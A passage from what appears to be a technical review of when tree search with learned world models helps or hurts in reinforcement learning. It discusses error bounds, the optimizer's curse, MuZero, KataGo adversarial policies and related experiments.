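They also prove that nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, by constructing a case that reaches it. In the real environment of this case, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a 2 percent chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward from then on.

Both limits require ε_T to be small for every state and action, including unrecorded ones. Luo, Xu and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this is hard to achieve or even to check, because training reduces the average error on recorded data, not the largest error anywhere. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, ε_T can rise to its maximum of 2. With a discount of 0.95, Lobel and Parr's limit then guarantees almost nothing, because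 it is 19 out of a possible 20.

Luo and colleagues also give a version that uses the average error on the recorded data, ε_m, and adds a term for how far the policy is from the one that collected the data:

|V − V̂| ≤ √2 · R · γ · √ε_m / (1 − γ)² + 2√2 · R · √ε_π / (1 − γ)²

R is the highest possible reward. ε_π measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in the state where they differ most. If a search settles on an action that the data-collecting policy took 1% of the time, ε_π is ln 100, or about 4.6. With R = 1 and a discount of 0.95, the second term alone is over 2,400, although no value can exceed 20. If the data-collecting policy never took the action, the term is infinite. The model may still be right about such actions, but the theorem no longer limits the error.

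Jiang argues that people blame compounding errors too much. He averages the model's error over the states and actions the policy encounters, and finds that the value error grows only linearly with the number of steps that count toward the value. Almost no method that learns from single steps can do better. Luo and colleagues call the growth quadratic, but the disagreement is mostly about units, since Jiang measures the error relative to the highest possible value.

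Jiang thinks the problem lies in the single-step prediction. Many models learn to minimise the distance between the predicted and the real state, but a predicted state can be very close to the real one and still be impossible. The lemma counts such a prediction as completely wrong. In practice, the error does little harm if neighbouring states have similar values, but placing a ball one pixel to the wrong side of a paddle can change the result of a game. A path may therefore fail because of one small error at a critical moment rather than many that add up.

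How quickly predictions deteriorate also depends on the model. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three models on simulated robot tasks. One model's predictions began to deviate substantially from the recordings after about 50 steps and were badly corrupted by step 100 in all three examples from one benchmark. A model trained with Hierarchical Forcing stayed closer to the recordings. Policies also improved when trained on longer imagined sequences, within the range tested. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists several such remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

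The strongest objection to the third premise is that looking further ahead can make a value more accurate. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. A program that looks H steps ahead adds H predicted rewards to γᴴ times its value estimate for the last state. With a discount γ of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 99 percent after one step but 13 percent after 200. If the value estimates are too high and the predicted rewards are fairly accurate, a longer look-ahead reduces the total error.

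The program NEUBAY trains a policy on imagined sequences, many of them hundreds of steps long. When a stricter cut-off shortened the sequences, its average score on 12 simulated walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. These long sequences needed two safeguards. The first was layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a fixed scale. Without it, the predicted states in one test grew out of control after about ten steps. The second was to run 100 models and stop a sequence when their predictions differed more than they did anywhere in the recorded data.

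Length alone therefore does not ruin a prediction if the sequence stays where the models agree. NEUBAY did less well on medium-quality datasets that covered a narrow range of behavior, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15. It also follows one policy at a time, whereas a tree search branches into alternatives.

### Search on fixed datasets

A fixed dataset is the hardest test for tree search, because the program cannot try an action to find out whether the model was right. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless reports considerable success with MuZero Unplugged, a version of MuZero trained only by rerunning its search on stored games. For each of 46 Atari games, it learned from 200 million frames recorded by DQN, an older program, and it matched or beat DQN in 44 of the games.

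The researchers also compared ways of choosing actions after training. The table shows median scores over the 46 games, with DQN's score as 100.

| What the policy learned from | Policy without search | Highest value one step ahead | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded actions | 54.0 | 159.2 | 169.7 |
| The better recorded actions | 155.6 | 153.0 | 172.5 |
| The results of tree search | 203.2 | 239.9 | 265.3 |

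Tree search performed best in every row, so the benefit of searching outweighed any harm from fabricated states. However, its lead over a one-step look-ahead was a modest 7 to 13 percent.

Results were more mixed with less data. With 1 percent of the frames, MuZero Unplugged did far better than three specialised methods in Asterix, Breakout and Seaquest, but in Pong it scored −16.2, compared with 19.3 for the best of the three. In a cart-and-pole task with only 40 recorded episodes, it scored 343, compared with 869 for the best alternative. Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute this mainly to overfitting, in which a network memorises a small dataset instead of learning the general pattern.

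Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* that deep search is a poor fit for limited data. They describe the recorded states as a safe region, where the network's estimates are reliable. Branches of the tree leave this region, and outside it the prior, rewards, values and next states may all be wrong. MuZero Unplugged then trains the network on the search results, so the network learns these errors.

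Their alternative, ROSMO, applies the model only once to each action. It calculates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action looks than the state's current value:

A(s, a) = r + γ v(s′) − v(s)

Here *r* and *s′* are the model's predictions of the reward and the next state, and *v* is the value estimate. The policy's new target is proportional to the prior times e^A(s, a). If there are only two actions, with equal priors and advantages of 1 and −1, their targets are 88 and 12 percent. Because even one step can leave the safe region, ROSMO also trains the policy to imitate recorded actions that have a positive advantage.

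Liu and colleagues compared MuZero Unplugged and ROSMO on three small control tasks. With 1 percent of the data, MuZero Unplugged did poorly and ROSMO did much better. For a game of catching a falling object, they also created a dataset by replacing half of the player's actions with random ones. With that dataset, MuZero Unplugged scored 0.40 on average and ROSMO 0.92, out of a possible 1.

They also varied the number of simulations and the depth of the tree. MuZero Unplugged failed to learn with very few simulations, and it did poorly with many simulations and a deep tree. Limiting the depth recovered much of the lost performance. This is the most direct evidence that depth hurts performance on fixed data, since the program and the data stayed the same. The datasets were tiny by Atari standards, with 18,000 transitions for the catching game, which may explain why deep search hurt here but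 helped with 200 million frames.

On 12 Atari games, ROSMO scored 194 percent of DQN's level and MuZero Unplugged scored 151 percent. ROSMO reached 150 percent in one hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. These results are weaker evidence about search depth, because Liu and colleagues gave the tree search only 20 simulations, less than half of MuZero's usual number in Atari. MuZero Unplugged also had no imitation term, which ROSMO's one-step look-ahead needed when data was scarce. Tree search still did better in some games, such as Amidar, where it scored 76 and ROSMO scored 38.

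## Why picking the best-looking branch favours errors

Even if wrong predictions are rare, a search can act on them often, because it favours branches that look good, and some look good only because the model or the value estimate overrates them. When an error makes a good branch look bad instead, the search rarely explores that branch.

### The best of many guesses

Suppose every branch has a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is correct on average. But the highest of 10 estimates averages about 1.54, and the highest of 100 about 2.51, even though the program gets 0 whichever branch it chooses.

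James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. With N branches and normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the best-looking branch seems better than it is by roughly σ√(2 ln N). *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approximation to planning with learned models. It is somewhat too high for small N, but it shows how slowly the effect grows. A million branches give an overestimate of only about 4.9σ. The overestimate grows faster if the model occasionally makes very large errors, which a normal distribution almost rules out.

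Overestimation alone does not make a larger search harmful, because the chosen branch can still be better than the one a smaller search would choose. Suppose the true values and the estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 branches then has an estimated value of 2.18 and a true value of 1.09, while the best-looking of 100 has an estimated value of 3.55 and a true value of 1.77.

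A larger search does harm when errors are bigger on worse branches. Suppose one familiar branch is worth 1 and the model estimates it exactly. All other branches are worth 0, but the training data covers them poorly, so their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the search considers one unfamiliar branch, it still picks the familiar one 84 percent of the time. With five unfamiliar branches this falls to 42 percent, with ten to 18 percent and with twenty to 3 percent. The program's average result is therefore 1 when it considers only the familiar branch and 0.03 when it also considers twenty unfamiliar ones, although the model is no less accurate.

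*SAFER* (2026), which describes a planner for self-driving cars, shows that the loss from a bad choice depends on the errors in just two estimates. The chosen plan must have looked at least as good as the truly best one, so

true value of best plan − true value of chosen plan ≤ underestimate of best plan + overestimate of chosen plan

A model can be right about 99 plans out of 100 and still cause a bad choice if the search finds the one it is wrong about. Average accuracy over all plans is a poor measure of this risk.

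### When branches share an error

The overestimate is smaller if the branches' errors are positively correlated, because an error that adds the same amount to every estimate doesn't affect the choice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the part that differs between branches has √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 times the original standard deviation, so the overestimate is half as large.

| Number of branches | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.75 | Identical errors |
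|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 |

Branches of a tree often share errors because they share their first steps. Suppose a program has two possible first moves, both worth 0, and examines 50 continuations of each. If the model misjudges what one of these moves does, the error carries over to all 50 of its continuations. The program is then close to choosing between two guesses rather than 100, and it overestimates the better-looking move by about 0.56. This overestimate is smaller than it would be with 100 independent guesses, but examining more continuations won't reduce it. MCTS averages the results below each node, which reduces independent errors but not an error that the whole branch shares.

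*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. If policies may change from one time step to the next, every wrong model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same value. The theorem establishes only that such a pair exists. The two policies might differ very little in value, and a search might never compare them. For a relaxed definition of exploitability, the paper uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a planning horizon within which the model is safe.

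### Predicted gains and real gains

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at the same time. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict the next board. After training on 320,000 transitions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters got the whole board right 88 percent of the time when given every player's orders, but only 25 percent of the time when given one player's. An agent in a real game has only its own orders, since it doesn't know what its opponents will do.

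In one experiment, an agent played ten rounds inside a model trained on 20,000 samples, and the researchers then replayed its orders in an exact game engine. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories that decide the game) as it started with.

| Where the agent made its plan | Success inside the model | Success in the engine |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, with all players' orders given | 55.8% | 50.8% |
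| In the model, with only its own orders given | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| In the engine | – | 65.0% |

The model's predictions were far too optimistic when it had to predict the opponents' orders. But selection did not cause this excess optimism, because the agent followed a fixed policy and did not compare plans. Some of the replayed orders may also have failed because they were illegal on the real board.

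A second experiment did test selection. In each movement round the agent considered several sets of orders, predicted the board after each and chose the set with the best predicted result, judged mainly by the number of supply centres. When the model received only the agent's orders, the predicted gain kept growing as the number of candidates rose to 32, but the real gain did not. When it also received the opponents' orders, choosing among ten candidates worked nearly as well as choosing with the engine. The agent chose in the same way in both cases, so the benefit of more candidates depended on how accurate the predictions were. This agent looked only one round ahead, and its opponents followed a fixed policy.

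The same gap can appear within a single search. *CriticJEPA* (2026) follows a planner that adjusts its actions in up to 90 small steps, each lowering the predicted distance to a goal. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 steps, then levelled off at 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. In the block-pushing task that Pandya studied, the model predicted that the chosen plans would make 10.9 pixels of progress on average, but they made only 1.2, even though the model had trained on the broader data.

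Overestimates don't always come from picking the best-looking branch. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated robot task. With ten-step plans, they all overestimated their results by almost the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19. The paper attributes this to the value estimate, which was deliberately trained towards the high end of the observed results. It found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited model errors more than one that only sampled plans, although following gradients might be expected to have that effect.

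### Search that fails with an accurate model

In all these examples except the last, inaccurate predictions misled the search. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that search can also fail when the model is accurate.

The simplest example is a chain of states with ten actions in each. One action moves the agent forward, the other nine lead to a dead end, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. The program has a perfect model and perfect values. It samples 1,000 random sequences of actions and picks the best. If the sequences are three actions long, one in 1,000 avoids the dead ends, so the program finds such a sequence with probability 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If they are ten actions long, only one in ten billion avoids them, and the probability drops to about one in ten million.

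This is pure search error, but it is a weakness of random sampling more than of search in general. Chang and colleagues note that acting on the value function directly would avoid it. MCTS with the same values should also work well, because after one visit to each first action, nine would have a value of 0 and later simulations would concentrate on the tenth.

In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues compare two programs that control simulated robots, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. The programs have similar networks, but TD-MPC2 searches with its learned model before each action, while MR.Q acts without search and trains a model only to improve its internal representation. The experiment adds TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removes it from TD-MPC2. This search uses trajectory sampling, not MCTS. It samples sequences of three actions, scores each by its predicted rewards plus the value estimate at the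 end, and samples new sequences near the best ones.

Search made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17 tasks and TD-MPC2 better on 12 of the same 17. Prediction accuracy does not explain the difference. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the typical error in the predicted value of a plan was 4.0 for MR.Q and 41.2 for TD-MPC2, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

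Chang and colleagues trace the problem to how the value function learns. Training moves the value of a recorded action *a* in state *s* towards

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where *s′* is the next state and *π* the policy network. The recorded actions come from the search, but the formula assumes that the policy network acts from *s′* onwards. If the network's action differs from the ones the search takes, the data may not show its result, so an inflated value can persist. The search then favours plans that end in states with inflated values.

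The measurements fit this account. Adding search to MR.Q led to overestimated values in nearly every task, and the overestimate was smallest in Ant, the only task where search helped. This is a correlation, but the remedy tests the account more directly.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

MRS.Q, the program that Chang and colleagues built from MR.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in the training formula and when it scores plans. The functions tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so taking the minimum lowers the scores of unfamiliar plans most.

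This correction can be strong. If 100 branches are all worth 0 and each gets ten independent estimates with errors of standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate for a branch averages −1.54. The best-looking of the 100 branches then appears to be worth about −0.26, instead of 2.51 with a single estimate per branch. A familiar branch that is also worth 0, and on which the ten estimates agree, would win more often than not. In practice, the value functions are trained on the same data, so they share some errors that taking the minimum cannot remove.

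The table gives average scores on four groups of tasks. A score of 1 in Gym matches TD3, an older program without search. The other scores are points divided by 1,000.

| Tasks | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

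When Chang and colleagues reduced the ten value functions to two, the score fell by 0.63 in Gym and by 0.40 in HumanoidBench with hands, but by only 0.04 in the Control Suite. This is good evidence that overestimated values caused much of the harm in the first two groups. In the Control Suite, even the corrected search did slightly worse than no search. Keeping ten value functions and searching at every step also takes much more computation than MR.Q.

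These results do not apply directly to MuZero. Its policy network learns to imitate its search, so the mismatch between the two should be smaller. But MuZero's search also ends at learned value estimates, and selection can favour inflated estimates in the same way.

### Exact rules and wrong judgements

A search that uses exact rules produces no fabricated states, so any harm must have another cause. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) used an exact simulator for planning but scored the plans with a network that had learned from people's comparisons of pairs of recordings. At each step, the planner took a plan from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, made 256 noisy variations of it and executed the first action of their weighted average. A harder search puts more weight on the variations with the highest scores.

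In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run, the imitation policy scored 412 without search. Searching harder raised the score from 884 to 980 with the true reward as the scorer, but lowered it from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer, which was worse than not searching.

In another task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and one of the two researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips for the scorer. Where the researcher stated a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6 percent of the time. The weakest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but every search above a certain strength failed in all 20. Accurate labels on recorded behaviour did not ensure accurate scores for the plans the search chose. With 2,000 labels from a simulated teacher, strong search became safe in the drawer task but still did badly in a plate-sliding task.

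Some losses had causes other than the learned scorer. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, searching harder reduced the result from 575 to 396 even when the planner used the true reward. The robot often fell after the end of the planner's 20-step look-ahead.

The best-known example in a board game involves KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines neural networks with MCTS and has the exact rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), such opponents won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, although amateurs easily beat these opponents.

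The attack still worked when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's networks misjudged some positions, and the search failed to correct the mistake in time. None of these positions were fabricated, since every position in KataGo's tree was reachable.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training, which made the attack less reliable but did not stop it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one retrained opponent beat the December 2023 network in 65 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Another beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

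In these games the opponent selected for errors by steering towards positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. The results show that serious value errors can remain after a very large search, but not that KataGo's own search favours such errors, or how often they occur against ordinary opponents.

### Separating model error from search error

A failed plan does not show whether the search or the model caused the failure, but a known solution can help. Jia and colleagues collected failed plans from robot tasks and used the planner's own model to score a working plan for each task. If the working plan scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search had missed a plan that the model would have scored highest. Otherwise, the model had scored a failing plan at least as well as the working one.

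The planner starts with 300 random action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near them and repeats. The table shows its results with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features. PushT is a block-pushing task, and Metaworld is a set of robot-arm tasks.

| | PushT | Metaworld |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in which the search missed a better-scoring solution | 29 of 34 | 0 of 67 |
| Successes with the normal search | 62 of 96 | 45 of 112 |
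| Successes with a search four times as large | 70 of 96 | 43 of 112 |

The larger search helped only when the search, rather than the model, had caused the failure. In Metaworld, it found plans with better predicted outcomes in 108 of the 112 tasks, but the real outcomes did not improve accordingly. With a second world model, JEPA-WM, the larger search raised successes in Metaworld from 27 to 34, though the increase may be due to chance.

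Wrong predictions explain the failures in Metaworld better than a bad measure of success does. The planner judges a plan by how close the predicted result is to an image of the goal. When Jia and colleagues applied this measure to the real results, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.54 on the predicted results. In one task, the planner chose a plan because the model predicted that the door would open fully, but the real door stayed half open.

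Jia and colleagues also made the model worse by storing the numbers in DINO-WM's prediction network with less precision, while keeping the PushT tasks and the planner the same. On a set of 32 tasks, the share of failures due to wrong scores rose from 22 percent at full precision to 80 percent at 6 bits and 100 percent at 3 bits. This is strong evidence that the model's accuracy can determine which kind of failure is most common.

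In other tasks, a better model would help little. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced a learned model with the true dynamics and kept the same planner. Success rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, but fell from 87.7 to 85.5 percent in one where an agent has to go through a doorway. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures with the cube and 86 of the 87 with the doorway, neither of the two recorded rounds of planning contained a plan that reached the goal.

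Pandya separately changed how a planner proposed plans and how it scored them. When the exact simulator scored the plans that the learned model had proposed, the block covered 12.2 percentage points more of the target. When the simulator helped propose plans but the learned model still scored them, there was no detectable improvement. The main problem in that task was choosing among plans, not producing them.

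Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, changed the search but kept the same models, which take actions as input in blocks of five. The standard planner draws all five at random, so they partly cancel out and it rarely tests a sustained movement. The new planner draws one action and repeats it five times. Over 1,188 attempts with three models, this reduced failures from 135 to 61, so at least 55 percent of the original failures were avoidable with the same models and the same amount of computation.

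Yin and colleagues count all avoidable failures as search errors, including those in which the planner picks a plan whose score from the model is too high. Their results with a planner that executes only the best-scoring candidate show how this happens. The standard planner executes the average of its best candidates. When the best-candidate planner repeated each action five times, its successes on Push-T fell from 52 to 34 of 96. In 24 of these tasks that were examined more closely, 35 percent of the movements it chose were outside the range of the training data. By the model's own measure, the typical plan ended four times as far from the goal as predicted. With the averaging planner, less than 1 percent of the movements were outside that range, and the predictions were nearly right.

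## When a larger tree helps and when it hurts

If a larger tree contains more fabricated states and selection favours the overrated ones, performance should rise with the size of the search at first, then level off and eventually fall. The fall should come sooner when the model is less accurate. Researchers can test this by changing only the number of simulations a trained program runs. In such tests, some programs kept improving, some levelled off and some got worse. But a larger search can also reduce performance when the program uses exact rules, so a decline alone does not show that model errors caused it.

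### MuZero with longer searches

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero for Go with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds. When they gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, it kept getting stronger as the search time increased and matched a search that used the exact rules. This is the best evidence against the general claim that larger trees do harm, since a tree of this size must contain many moves that a good player would never make.

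In Atari, where MuZero had trained with 50 simulations, the average score rose with the number of simulations up to about 100 and then fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. However, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. The prior may therefore have already learned most of what search can add, in which case searching with a perfect model would help little.

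### What search adds after training

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested MuZero on eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the block-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man called Minipacman, and three simulated control tasks. They switched tree search on and off at different stages. In the table, an untrained network's score is 0 percent and the full program's is 100 percent.

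| Where the program used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choice of actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choice of actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit from search came during training. In a separate comparison of trained programs on every task except Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points over the prior alone. Raising the budget to 625 simulations, from the usual 10 to 50, lowered the median score by 4.7 points. More simulations helped slightly in Sokoban and one control task, hurt in Minipacman, and had no clear effect elsewhere.

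Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the learned model with an exact simulator and kept the prior and value estimates. Larger searches still raised the median score by only about 2 points over the usual program, which supports the explanation that search had little left to add in most of these tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the score more than doubled with 625 exact simulations. The simulator may exaggerate that gain, since it reveals things a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

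The clearest test of the argument used Minipacman mazes that the program had not seen in training. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, they began to fall only at 3,125. The program and the mazes were the same, so the learned model caused the earlier decline. The exact simulator doesn't fabricate states, so Hamrick and colleagues attribute the later decline to errors in the value estimates and the prior.

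They found more evidence of value errors when they replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value, but this worked much worse than following the prior. The value estimates were apparently less accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's reward predictions are also worst for these actions.

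### Decoding MuZero's search tree

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) showed in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that large trees contain impossible states. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (where five stones in a row wins), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. Alongside it, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the real board or screen from the hidden states at the starting position and after each of five unrolled steps. For the Atari games, they also used EfficientZero's consistency loss.

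The decoder's effect on play was inconsistent. It added 89 Elo points in Go and 49 in Gomoku. It raised the average score in Ms. Pac-Man from 3,733 to 4,529 but lowered it in Breakout from 383 to 359.

The decoded boards were accurate for positions like those in recent training games and blurrier for positions from the start of training. When Guei and colleagues unrolled the model, the boards stayed clear for the first few steps but were blurry by step 20. The decoded Atari images got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even before unrolling, so the dynamics function was not the only source of error.

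They then decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree. Legal positions produced clear boards. The boards were blurry when a player had put a stone on an occupied point or when play had continued after the game was over. For example, after Black won by completing five in a row, the search went on to a move that also gave White five. MuZero's search does not rule out either kind of impossible position below the root.

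The share of nodes past the end of the game grew as the real game neared its end and as the tree got larger. If Black has a winning move, the first simulation to try it adds a node in which the game is over. The move has a high value, so later simulations keep returning to it, and each return adds another node past the end. A search with 1,600 simulations has many more chances to add these nodes than one with 16, so in this case, at least, impossible states make up a larger share of its tree.

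These states did surprisingly little harm. Guei and colleagues took 500 recent games and unrolled the model to 100 steps past the end of each. The value estimates matched the real result for about the first ten of those steps, then became less accurate. In the example, White's late five in a row did not change the prediction that Black had won. This is probably because MuZero's training treats a finished game as a state that never changes. The test covered only moves past the end of a game, so it does not show that the values are right after a stone is placed on an occupied point.

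Finally, Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per search. They had trained the programs with only 16 in the board games and 18 in Atari.

| Game | Effect of more simulations |
|---|---|
| Go | Stronger play |
| Gomoku | Stronger play |
| Pong | No change |
| Breakout | Worse after thousands of simulations |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Worse after thousands of simulations |

The ranking roughly fits the quality of the pictures, which were clearest in the board games. Pong is a weak test because the program already scored close to the maximum. For Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors in the unrolled values eventually mislead the search. They did not repeat the test with exact simulators, so value errors at correctly predicted states could also be responsible. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, Hamrick and colleagues found a large gain with an exact simulator,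 which suggests that the learned model's errors are the cause.

### When averaging removes errors

Guei and colleagues explain MuZero's success with inaccurate hidden states by the way MCTS averages its results. Suppose that each simulation through a branch returns the branch's true value μ plus an error δ. After *n* visits, the average is

μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

If the errors are independent and average zero, they largely cancel. When a single error is typically 0.3, the error in the average over 100 visits is typically 0.3 / √100 = 0.03, which is small enough for the search to distinguish a branch worth 0.6 from one worth 0.4. With enough visits, MCTS would still find the best action.

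More visits do not reduce a constant bias. If every estimate in the branch worth 0.4 is 0.3 too high, its average approaches 0.7 as visits increase, and it still ranks above an accurately estimated branch worth 0.6. Such a bias does harm only when it differs between branches, as it can when the training data covers one branch well and the other poorly.

Errors within a branch can also be partly shared. If errors of size 0.3 have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging over 100 visits reduces the error only to about 0.21, and further visits barely help.

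To see which case applies to MuZero, Guei and colleagues averaged its predicted values over 1, 15 or 30 unrolled steps and compared them with averages from the real positions. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps made the error much smaller, which suggests that the model overestimates some values and underestimates others. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because the errors mostly had the same sign.

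This is reasonable evidence that averaging helps in Go, but it comes from moves in recorded games, whereas a search tree also averages over moves that nobody played. The comparison also measures error against MuZero's value estimates for the real positions, so it misses any mistakes in those estimates. A search also returns more often to branches that it overrates, so it samples errors unevenly. Guei and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes that the average error shrinks as the search continues. That assumption may hold in Go but fail in a game where the model consistently overrates some unfamiliar action.

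### Getting worse with perfect information

Averaging alone can make a larger search worse, even when the program has the exact rules and the correct value of every position. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) shows this for classic MCTS, which has no policy prior, in artificial two-player games where every position is a win for one side or the other. Each winning position has at least one move that keeps the win. The critical rate is the probability that each other move loses it.

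Suppose the first player is winning, each position offers two moves, and the critical rate is 1, so exactly one move keeps the win. The table shows the share of later positions that are wins for the first player after each first move, counting every possible continuation.

| Moves from the start | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 69% | 66% |

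The deeper positions include so many blunders by both players that the first move hardly affects the share of wins. If the search explores too evenly, these positions dominate its averages, and the two moves look almost equally good. A small search that sees only the first few levels would choose correctly more often.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that a larger search does worse in games with a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is high enough. The proof needs an unrealistically high constant, more than 300 for a search of only 100 nodes. But in experiments with less accurate values, modelled mostly on the evaluations of the chess program Stockfish, the decline appeared at every constant they tried. They used 500 games per setting and searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. With a critical rate of 0.9, the decline depended on the other settings, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

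They estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled have critical rates above 0.9, so the condition is plausible. But they did not show that the decline occurs in real chess, where the rate varies between positions. A good policy prior should reduce the problem in AlphaZero and MuZero, because it keeps most simulations away from obvious blunders.

### ReSCALE: changing how the search divides its budget

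A search over reasoning text can also get worse as it grows, even though each next state is known exactly. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran an AlphaZero-style search with Llama2-7B, an open language model from 2023. They fine-tuned the model on worked solutions and trained a value network on sampled answers. Each action in the search is one line of reasoning.

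Their alternative, ReSCALE, keeps the language model and value network but changes how the search selects actions. At the root, it uses Gumbel MuZero's random draw and elimination rounds. The table shows average accuracy on school math problems (GSM8K) and the Game of 24.

| Search budget | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game of 24, standard | Game of 24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
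| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the large standard search did no better than writing 32 separate solutions and choosing the one with the highest value. The search used 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem, while the simpler method used 3,500 and solved 53.4 percent of the problems.

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined search trees that had led to wrong answers. The standard search had put most of its visits into a few actions, and the imbalance grew with the budget. Because the search tends to pick the most visited action, it missed better ones. In Nguyen and Ramanujan's games, the search has the opposite fault and spreads its visits too evenly. ReSCALE's accuracy on GSM8K was 60.1 percent. It fell by 4.7 points without the elimination rounds and by 1.7 points without the random noise.

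The model and value network stayed the same, so the selection rule must account for much of the decline on GSM8K, which makes it largely a search error. Value errors may still have contributed, since one line overrated early on could attract the visits that then accumulate. The evidence for the Game of 24 is weaker because the decline was only 1.4 points, little more than the spread between settings. ReSCALE's improvement from the medium to the large budget on GSM8K was also too small to be sure of. Larger budgets used wider and deeper trees as well as more simulations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of simulations.

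ReSCALE does not explain the declines in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, or the early decline in Minipacman's new mazes, where an exact simulator delayed the drop with the same selection rule. Dividing visits better among actions also would not correct a false prediction. If a model predicts that a grasp will succeed when it would actually miss, the search will still overvalue that grasp, even if it compares the candidate actions more evenly.

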